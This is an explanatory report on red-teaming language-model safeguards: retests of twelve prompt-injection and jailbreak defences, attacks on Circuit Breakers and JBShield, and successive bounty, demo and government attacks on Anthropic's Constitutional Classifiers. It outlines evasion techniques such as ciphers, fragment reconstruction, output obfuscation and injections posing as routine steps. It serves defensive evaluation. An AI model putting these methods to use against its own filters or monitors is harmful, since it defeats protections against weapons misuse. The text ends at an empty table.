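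Success is also harder to judge. Non-experts may be unable to tell whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work. If a language model is the judge, a developer could use the same judge as an output filter. The defence would then get a perfect score while letting through every harmful answer that the judge misses.

Adversarial attacks are also harder to search for in text than in images. Simple programs find adversarial images better than people do, because a program can adjust pixels by tiny amounts and follow the gradient. Text changes one word or word fragment at a time, and a small change can have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known automated method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a string of 20 word fragments. In 2025, expert humans still routinely did better by trial and error.

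Companies may also update their models without announcing it, so a second tester can't be sure of attacking the same system as the first. Without a common attack to run, many developers of language-model defences have gone back to testing them on fixed lists of old prompts.

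## Twelve language-model defences retested in 2025

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a group of fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere, published retests of twelve language-model defences. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. In the retests, attacks on most of the twelve succeeded in more than 90% of test cases.

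### The defences

Three of the defences add wording to the model's input. Spotlighting marks or encodes material from outside sources and tells the model not to obey any instructions inside it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material so the model doesn't lose track of the request. RPO, which is aimed at jailbreaks, automatically searches for a protective prompt that blocks a collection of known attacks.

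Three more defences change the model through training. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train it to ignore instructions in the part of its input reserved for outside material, such as emails and web pages. Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence described in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), trains the model so that starting to write something harmful pushes it into an internal state from which it can't usefully continue.

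Four of the twelve defences are filters. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google, which has not published its design.

The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel has a detector model repeat a hidden key while reading suspicious text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since those actions probably came from the outside material rather than the user.

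### The attacks

The researchers who retested the defences used four kinds of attack. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes some text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the best attempts to write new ones.

The gradient attack was GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the 256,000-query method mentioned above, which uses white-box access to choose which word fragments to swap. The team considers gradient attacks unreliable on language models and used GCG only against RPO.

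In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model with no safety training wrote the attacks, and the team kept retraining it on the scores those attacks received. The model had 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case. The team also gave it the methods section of the paper describing each defence.

The search attack kept a pool of candidate texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the promising ones, and another model scored each result from 1 to 10. The attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario and needed only black-box access, although against the filters it also received the detector's confidence score. The fourth kind of attack came from people competing for prizes in an online contest.

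For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work. It assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, and it did not try to minimise how much each attack used. The results therefore show whether someone can break a defence, but not how little computing power that might take.

### Before and after

The table compares earlier success rates with those of the automated retests. The first seven rows are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent encounters hidden hostile instructions.

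| Defence | Earlier rate | Who measured it | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28% | Retesters | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | Retesters | 95% |
| Protect AI | 15% | Retesters | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | Retesters | 94% |
| Model Armor | 28% | Retesters | 90% |
| PIGuard | 0% | Retesters | 71% |
| MELON | 0% | Retesters | 89% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | Defence's authors | 96% |
| StruQ | 0–2% for hand-written attacks, 58% for GCG (Llama) | Defence's authors | 100% |
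| Circuit Breakers | 3.8% on average (Llama 3) | Defence's authors | 100% |

The other two defences, RPO and Data Sentinel, don't fit the table. Reinforcement learning broke RPO in 98% of cases, and GCG broke it in 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model perform a task other than the user's. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model, and the detector missed every attack.

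Only the last three rows of the table compare a defence's published result with a retest. In the first seven, the retesters ran both tests, and the earlier rate comes from a single attack template supplied with AgentDojo. Those seven rows show how misleading the results of a static attack can be, but not that such results misled the defences' developers.

Spotlighting's starting figure also depends on the model. Nasr and colleagues quote a static attack success rate as low as 1%, which matches their run on Meta-SecAlign, a model with its own defence whose rate was already 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%. The rate did rise from 1% to over 95%, but most of the initial protection came from the model.

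The results on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, show the weakness of static tests even more clearly. The template never worked on it, even with no added defence, so a developer who used the template to test any of these defences on GPT-5 Mini could have reported a perfect score. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The retesters think a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test that.

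The static and search success rates also measure different things. The static rate is the share of scenarios in which one fixed text worked, and the search rate is the share in which at least one of up to 800 attempts worked, so some of the gap comes from repeated attempts. On Gemini, though, the search's median number of queries before a first success was only 14 to 46, depending on the defence, compared with 13 with no defence.

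PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it cut Gemini's completion rate on AgentDojo's legitimate tasks from 74% without a defence to 39%. A filter that blocks so much ordinary work will also block some attacks, and it is unclear how many it would still stop if its developers loosened it enough for everyday use.

### What the defences' authors had already found

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), one of the three training defences, counted an attack as successful if it made the model print a chosen word. In the team's own tests, hand-written attacks worked in at most 2% of cases. TAP, in which one language model writes and refines attacks on another, worked in 9% of cases on a Llama model and 36% on a Mistral model. GCG worked in 58% and 56% respectively. The team reported all of these results and wrote that StruQ was not yet fully secure, so readers who remembered only the near-zero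 figure missed evidence that was in the paper.

The StruQ team had also designed an attack against its own system. StruQ uses reserved symbols to separate instructions from outside material, and a filter removes those symbols from anything an outsider supplies. The team tested this part of the system, which it had invented, by trying lookalike symbols that the filter would miss, and none worked in more than 1% of cases. In the 2025 retest, most of the attacks instead posed as instructions from the system's operator, and they succeeded in every case.

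Nasr and colleagues had to check these successes by hand because their own scoring could also be misleading. Against StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score was little evidence about the defence.

Meta-SecAlign's developers trained the model only on simple, fixed injections. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports a 1.9% success rate for static attacks on AgentDojo. The retesters measured 5% with a static attack on their own selection of AgentDojo scenarios. The paper's 2026 revision also reports that GCG attacks succeeded 47.1% of the time on another benchmark, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model. The revision cites the retest and acknowledges that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

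Circuit Breakers came from a team with unusual experience of attacking models. Zou had helped to invent the GCG attack with Carlini and Nasr, who later took part in the retest. Three of the team had also helped to write HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests and attacks on which they tested the defence. They ran a wide range of attacks and called their method "attack-agnostic" because it acts on the harmful output rather than on any particular way of asking for it. But they chose the method's settings using static attacks from HarmBench.

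One of their tests was an embedding attack, which directly changes the numbers that represent the input inside the model. The attacker needs white-box access but isn't limited to text a person could type. The attack succeeded for 15.7% of requests on a Mistral model and 9.6% on Llama 3. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised both figures to 100% with three changes. The first two, a different optimisation method and a more meaningful starting text, together brought the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. The third was to generate 20 responses for each request while the attack was running and count a success if any was harmful.

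They did no further tuning and used the original code and automated judge. They manually checked 20 responses that the judge had called harmful and found one mistake, but other responses to the same request were harmful.

Schwinn and Geisler became suspicious because an attacker who can change the input without limit should always succeed, and the reported attack had not. A similar clue had exposed the image defence that appeared to recognise flat grey pictures. Here, too, the defenders had thought of the right attack but run a weak version of it.

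The result has limited practical relevance to closed commercial models, because their users can't change the internal numbers. Zou and colleagues had called the attack unrealistically strong. The 2025 retest is more worrying for those models because it used reinforcement learning to write ordinary text and still reached 100% on HarmBench.

### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that the organisers placed where an AgentDojo agent would read it. Participants could then watch the agent's reasoning and actions. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that some models had defences. Shorter successful entries earned more points, and the shortest in each challenge won $200.

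Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the contest and the automated search, so the team could compare them:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who attempted all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

In the first row, a scenario counts as broken if anyone succeeded. That is the right measure for a developer who wants to know whether a vulnerability exists, but it compares hundreds of people with one run of a search program. Nasr and colleagues note that the search varies a lot from run to run and would probably benefit from several independent attempts.

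The comparison with individuals is closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The search beat two of them and lost to the third by about two scenarios. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, while the search followed the same procedure each time. Three people are too few to say much about how a typical expert would compare with the search.

The number of attempts is not a fair measure of effort, because a person writes slowly and a program can easily make hundreds of attempts. The participants included beginners as well as skilled attackers, and the organisers suspected that some had submitted the same text repeatedly, so the average submission is a poor guide to what a good attacker can do.

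The share of successful submissions can make a defence look counterproductive. In the Spotlighting challenge on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with the defence and 28.8% without it. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or the same people got better with practice, rather than because Spotlighting helped the attackers. For GPT-5 Mini, the shares were below 1% both with and without Spotlighting.

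The contest is still strong evidence that the defences had hidden weaknesses. Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. They had no description of the defences, so getting past a defence did not always require detailed knowledge of it. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless recommend that companies give human red teamers those details, because a test should represent the strongest attacker. They also urge academic researchers to spend some time attacking their own defences by hand, since the inventor of a defence is often best placed to find its weaknesses.

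### Old strategies in new places

The automated search tried encodings, deliberate misspellings, other languages, unusual formats and fake system messages. The researchers did not notice a completely new strategy among them. Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a routine step that the agent had to complete before it could help the user. These injections may contain nothing obviously harmful, so filters have difficulty recognising them. Repeating the user's request doesn't help if the agent treats the extra step as part of that request.

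The observation comes from a quick look, not a systematic classification, and it covers only the search. If it is right, the defenders were vulnerable mostly to known techniques that nobody had adapted to their particular system. A longer list of old attacks might have caught some of these failures, but not all, because the exact wording often had to fit the user's task and the agent's tools.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar result several months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). They tested eight defences against prompt injection on 100 test cases, using two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The defences were three detectors, warnings in the prompt, marks around outside material, sandwiching, paraphrasing, and further training. They tested two of these only on Vicuna because they did not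 suit the Llama agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of the test cases for every combination of defence and model tested.

These attacks were also adapted from older jailbreak methods, mainly GCG. To beat a detector, the team optimised a string both to make the agent follow the hostile instruction and to make the detector classify the text as harmless. Protect AI's detector had caught 61% of the original attacks, but it caught 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

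Adapting the attack to the defence made a large difference even when the starting method was the same. A GCG string built for an undefended Vicuna agent succeeded in 24% of cases against a filter for unnatural text, while an attack designed to produce natural-looking text succeeded in 76%. Against paraphrasing, which rewrites outside material before the agent reads it, adaptation raised the success rate from 53% to 79% on Vicuna and from 8% to 54% on Llama.

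Zhan and colleagues had white-box access to the agent, the defence and the prompts, which many real attackers would lack. They also tested each defence alone and did not measure how much it interfered with normal work. They compared two kinds of attack that they ran themselves, so the comparison can't show how far the defences' inventors had overstated their results. But both they and the 2025 retesters broke Protect AI's detector and sandwiching, the first team with gradients and the second with a search that didn't need them, so those defences evidently had weaknesses that more than one method could find.

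### Attackers who had worked on defences

The retest was not done entirely by outsiders. Chawin Sitawarin, one of its main contributors, had co-written StruQ and is also named in the acknowledgements of *SecAlign* (2024), the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign. In 2026 Sitawarin co-wrote SecPO, a newer defence against prompt injection.

According to the retest's list of contributions, Milad Nasr ran the reinforcement-learning attacks, the kind that broke StruQ, while Sitawarin ran the search that broke Meta-SecAlign. Sitawarin may have helped in other ways, since the team shared ideas and drafts, but this was not quite a case of someone breaking their own defence. Still, a team that included one of StruQ's authors broke it completely. By then the team had a different aim, stronger attack tools and another year and a half of research.

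Sander Schulhoff's connection to prompt sandwiching is looser. The retest's source for the technique is Schulhoff's one-minute guide, *Sandwich Defense*. In it, Schulhoff credits someone called Altryne with the discovery, gives no success rate and warns that one type of attack is known to beat the defence. Schulhoff had documented a weak defence, so breaking it did not contradict the guide. Schulhoff also runs HackAPrompt, which organises red-teaming contests, and therefore has a commercial interest in the finding that human attackers remain valuable.

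More awkwardly, the retesters left out CaMeL, a defence that five of them had co-written. In CaMeL, an agent plans its actions before it reads any outside material, so text that arrives later can't change the plan. The team excluded CaMeL and similar systems from the search because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That is a sound technical reason, and they add that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. They also suggest a fairer test, using scenarios in which the agent's next action has to depend on what it reads. Until someone runs that test, the twelve breaks don't show whether this type of defence works.

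### Breaking a defence and testing its replacement

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) broke JBShield, another team's defence against jailbreaks, then proposed their own replacement and attacked that as well.

JBShield looks for two signals in a model's internal activity, one suggesting that the request is harmful and the other that it contains a jailbreak. The detector raises an alarm only if both signals are strong, so an attacker needs to weaken just one. JBShield's inventors had tried an adaptive version of GCG that weakened the harm signal and strengthened the jailbreak signal, and reported that it never succeeded on Llama 3. Derya and Sunar could not repeat that test because the inventors had not described the attack in enough detail or released its code.

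They therefore built their own attack in stages, with white-box access and a limit of 600 optimisation steps per request. The first version suppressed only the model's tendency to refuse. JBShield caught almost all of these attempts, and between 1% and about 6% succeeded. Another version weakened only the harm signal and succeeded 50% of the time. The final version did both and succeeded 53.4% of the time. That rate fell to 30.7% when JBShield also altered the model's internal activity to steer it back towards a refusal.

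Derya and Sunar calculated these percentages only from requests for which the program produced a usable attack. The final version did so for 88 of 100 requests, so 53.4% means about 47 successes. The simpler version produced 94 attacks and half of them succeeded, which is also 47. The final version therefore had a higher success rate but no more successes. Both rates are far above the 0% that JBShield's inventors reported for their own attack, even though that attack targeted the right signal.

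The replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), takes measurements at three layers of the model and at the last five word fragments of the input. It flags inputs whose measurements match neither ordinary harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones, which the model should refuse by itself. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary requests by mistake, RTV caught all 164 of the attacks that Derya and Sunar created against JBShield.

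They then wrote two new attacks with full knowledge of RTV. The better one succeeded for 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many steps on average as the attack on JBShield. This is a serious self-test, and more than many defenders do. But most attempts used nearly all of their 600 steps, so an attacker who allowed more steps might do better. All the tests used one model, and the researchers left for future work attacks on the model's internal numbers, like the one that broke Circuit Breakers.

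RTV did worst against PAIR, an attack its inventors had not designed, which uses one language model to rewrite a request in natural language until another model answers it. RTV caught 58% of PAIR prompts, while JBShield had caught 77%. RTV also did worse than JBShield on ordinary GCG attacks and on AutoDAN, another automated method, although JBShield had been trained on examples of each type of attack. An attacker facing RTV might therefore start with PAIR rather than the inventors' 7% attack. PAIR got past the detector 42% of the time, although the model may then have refused some of those requests.

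## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under five successive tests

JBShield and RTV have each faced only a few testers. Many more people have attacked Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Between 2024 and early 2026, bounty hunters, Anthropic researchers, members of the public and government testers tried to get past some version of them. Anthropic changed the classifiers between tests, so results may differ because of those changes as well as the different testers.

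### How the classifiers work

Anthropic began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for every category on the list. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team varied this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and applying jailbreak techniques. The team also asked a model to write new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreaks. They trained the classifiers on all of this and a large stock of harmless text.

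The first design used two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. One read the user's input. The other read only Claude's answer and estimated after each word fragment whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could stop the answer partway through. Because the output classifier did not receive the question, it might miss a harmful answer written in a secret code. The team therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code with the model.

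All the training attacks started from techniques Anthropic could already describe, although the model that wrote them could combine techniques in ways nobody had specified.

| Test | System | Testers | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty, 2024 | Prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 183 active participants | Over 3,000 hours | None |
| Synthetic attacks, published February 2025 | Revised classifiers on a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 10,000 prompts | None |
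| Public demo, February 2025 | Classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 339 participants | About 3,700 hours | 1 |
| Later bounty, published January 2026 | Constitutional Classifiers++ on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bounty hunters | About 1,700 hours | None |
| Automated attack, published February 2026 | Classifiers in use on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 660,000 queries | 1 |

### A private bounty on a very strict prototype

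Anthropic ran the private bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, among them professors, experienced red teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and gave them two months to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions. A report could earn up to $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

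The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's account is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues put the most likely figure at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which may have been too high.

An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points for relevant detail as the unprotected model did. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six even with all their reports combined.

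One report that first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak actually relied on a software fault. The output classifier correctly flagged the response, but the fault let up to 128 more tokens through afterward. Anthropic's researchers had not known about the fault, and they later recommended testing the whole system rather than only the classifiers.

Most of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it looked almost innocent, while others got Claude to write very long answers that scored points through length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. They may be right, but the developer both wrote the scoring rule and judged the successes under it to be weak. Sharma and colleagues also concede that participants who could earn the reward with half the detail had little reason to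 look for anything stronger.

A bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for a commercial product. The bounty showed that a very strict filter could withstand skilled attackers for two months, but Anthropic still had to find out how much of that protection would remain in a filter that customers could tolerate.

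### Anthropic's own 10,000 attacks

To make the classifiers usable, the team expanded the list of harmless topics, made the training examples more varied, reset the thresholds for blocking and switched to a smaller model. The revised classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

The team then used automatically generated jailbreaks to test a version of the classifiers for chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 such prompts succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The scoring was stricter on the defence than in the bounty, because an answer could count as harmful if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answers, including at least two harmful ones.

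The attacks came from published research, Anthropic's internal red teaming of its prototypes, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation. Some of those transformations had also gone into the training data, so the team set aside 5,681 attacks that used only techniques not used in training, including some entirely new ones and some written to get past classifiers. That is a much better precaution than holding back a random half of one collection, as the hypothetical poison-filter team did. But the same team still chose the techniques for both training and testing, and it also used its collection of jailbreaks to set the blocking thresholds.

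These attacks were also static, since prompts were not adapted after the classifiers blocked them. Sharma and colleagues noted that no single transformation had worked on all ten questions and took this as a sign that the classifiers would also protect against universal jailbreaks. That conclusion went beyond the evidence, because nobody had tried to turn a near miss into a universal jailbreak.

The success rate also depended heavily on where the prompts came from. When the researchers replayed a tenth of the queries from the private bounty, a Claude model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers gave harmful answers to about 14%, compared with 86% for the synthetic prompts. Many bounty hunters had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get them past the defenses, so even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16%. The two classifiers together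 cut the rate to 0.5%. Revised classifiers did better, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the bounty hunters had not written these prompts to attack the revised system.

### A week in public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count may leave out anyone who failed there.

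Four entrants passed all eight levels, all on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic judged that one, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case, which required feeding the model parts of one answer and changing the prompt considerably for some questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the remaining two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic announced the first prizes only on the third day and paid the four winners $55,000.

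The most successful approaches were ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. All were known types of attack, and Anthropic had used ciphers in its own synthetic test. The demo added people who could see an attempt fail, change it and try again.

Other differences may explain why the demo produced a universal jailbreak and the private bounty did not. The prototype was much stricter than the revised design. Demo participants had eight questions on one subject rather than ten on several. They could also get an automated verdict on each answer, while most bounty hunters had one retry per report. The bounty had 183 active testers and the demo had 339, so chance could account for some of the difference.

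Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. A criminal would have no grader to check a recipe and would have to test it by following it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on its real service it could update them and investigate users who kept triggering them.

### The attacks that forced a redesign

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty, with rewards of up to $25,000, on updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a two-classifier system on the same model. It defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as a jailbreak that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Red teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries, and four of them got answers to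 all eight questions. The finders reported that those four took an average of 27 hours each to find.

Two types of attack had exposed the weakness in the design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by giving dangerous chemicals innocent names. This exploits the output classifier's inability to see the question. Anthropic had foreseen the problem and trained the input classifier to look for codes, but it had underestimated how many ways a user could set one up.

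Government testers found similar attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the US and UK institutes with universal jailbreaks that broke harmful text into harmless-looking fragments. It also describes a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic decided that patching that jailbreak alone was not enough, so it restructured the safeguards. These testers had far more help than the public, including the classifiers' numerical scores, unprotected versions of the models, design documents and lists of known vulnerabilities. They also worked with Anthropic for months, sometimes in daily contact.

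Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer lowered its score to 49% and 32.3%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. This would especially hinder attackers without scientific training, who could not tell good answers from bad ones. But the large gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

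### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. An answer about food flavourings looks different if the user has just asked the model to use "food flavourings" to mean something else. In a bounty on Claude Opus 4, red teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. One was universal and took 100 hours to find.

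The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so the team put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. Bounty hunters made 569,000 queries to this two-stage system and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, none of them universal.

The final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a probe for the first stage, a simple calculation on Claude's internal activity while it reads and writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses numbers Claude has already produced. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.05%, and Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

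Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. The rate fell from 0.019 for the old design to 0.009 for each of the two intermediate versions and 0.005 for the final one, in which testers found a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If the final version had been no better than the two-stage system, testers would have found about 1.7 on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the old design's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations assume that every query has the same small, independent chance of success, which is certainly too simple, but they show that the bounty was too small to establish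 that the final version is more robust than the previous one.

For the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the bounty's top reward to $35,000, paid relatively more for universal jailbreaks, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions with their scoring guides. These changes should have made the search more effective, so they probably don't explain the lower rate.

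Anthropic's own tests had also become more independent. To compare probes and classifiers, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red teaming, all from people whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. The paper still warns that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up fitting a safeguard to a limited set of cases.

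### The AI Security Institute's automated attack

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. The only feedback this black-box attack used was whether the system had blocked each query, whereas the government teams that Anthropic described in 2025 had seen the classifiers' scores.

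The jailbreak worked on biological questions supplied by Anthropic that the program had not used while searching. The Institute scored the answers by how many specific technical details they contained. The average score rose from zero to 25.5%, and simple follow-up prompting raised it to 68%. These averages leave out queries that produced no answer, so the average over all queries was lower (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*). The program attacked only the classifiers, so the team used a simple jailbreak that a person had found to overcome Claude's own training to refuse.

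Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had beaten the classifiers. The technique itself was also new.

The $330 covers only the queries. UK AISI's researchers spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. UK AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. The attack triggers the classifiers a great many times before it succeeds, so an ordinary customer who tried it would probably lose the account. UK AISI adds that Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled attackers, who might have less time, fewer queries and difficulty implementing the method. That aim is reasonable, but it limits the conclusions the bounty results can support. The method could become easier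 to use if someone with the necessary skill shared a working program.

The same method beat the filter that screens users' inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5, with an average score of 75.6%. It took about 800,000 queries and about $210. The Institute used different questions for each company's filter, so the two scores don't show which filter was weaker.

Neither the Institute nor Anthropic has named the version of the classifiers that the attack defeated, but it was very probably earlier than the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system. Davies and colleagues attacked the classifiers that were guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. Anthropic began a trial of the final system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic on 1 December, as a "shadow" deployment, which runs a new system alongside the one in use. The Institute's result is compatible with Anthropic's finding that bounty hunters had no universal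 jailbreak for the final version, but that finding doesn't show that the final version would have stopped the automated attack.

UK AISI also describes its target as a defence that had withstood 3,700 hours of human red teaming with only one universal jailbreak. Those hours come from the February 2025 demo, nine months earlier, so the Institute's program and the demo's participants probably attacked different versions.

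The Institute told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it and withheld the details needed to repeat it. Both have since developed specific countermeasures. The Institute mainly recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries, because improving a classifier that judges each exchange separately may only slow the attack down. Anthropic's bounties and demo had tested how well the classifiers judged individual exchanges, but not whether the company would notice someone sending hundreds of thousands of queries.

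### What one group of testers found after another had missed it

Only one comparison in this history is clearly between tests of the same system. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't say who employed these experts, so inside knowledge may have helped, along with skill, time and tools.

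The synthetic test and the public demo are the next closest match. Both dealt with chemical weapons and used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Anthropic did not say whether the classifiers were identical. The people who succeeded in the demo used mostly familiar techniques, which suggests that Anthropic's researchers had missed particular combinations and wordings rather than whole categories of attack.

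It is less clear what the first bounty hunters missed. They had already tried encodings and had split harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts, the same broad approaches that later worked. They may have failed more because the prototype was strict than because they lacked imagination.

Some failures lay outside all five tests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes Anthropic's disclosure that its biological classifiers had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated some 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem. When Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, it marked 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming.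 Nobody needed a jailbreak on those platforms, and a tester attacking the public product would not have found the gap.

Anthropic has since automated more of its search for jailbreaks. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anvil, a red-teaming system built on Claude. In one bounty on biological classifiers, human testers spent 430 hours and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 of 24 biology test combinations and matched them in the other. Its developers include Chawin Sitawarin, who worked on the 2025 retests.

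## Biological safeguards tested by hired experts and government institutes

Most people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers were competing for a prize. OpenAI recruited or invited most of the outsiders who tested its biological safeguards before release. It publishes their results in system cards, which describe the testing of each new model.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs by itself. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as able to help a novice cause severe biological harm, though without definite evidence that it could. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to give no detailed practical advice on research that could also help someone make them. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a second model,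 the monitor, checks those and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI also bans users who keep asking for such material. It expects that an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months, so it concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks.

### What each group found

Besides individual experts, OpenAI used the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI and Gray Swan, a company that runs an online red-teaming arena. The UK and US government institutes also had early access. The table combines the ChatGPT agent figures with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 (released in August 2025) and those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A dash means OpenAI gave no figure or description.

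| System | Testers | Effort | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
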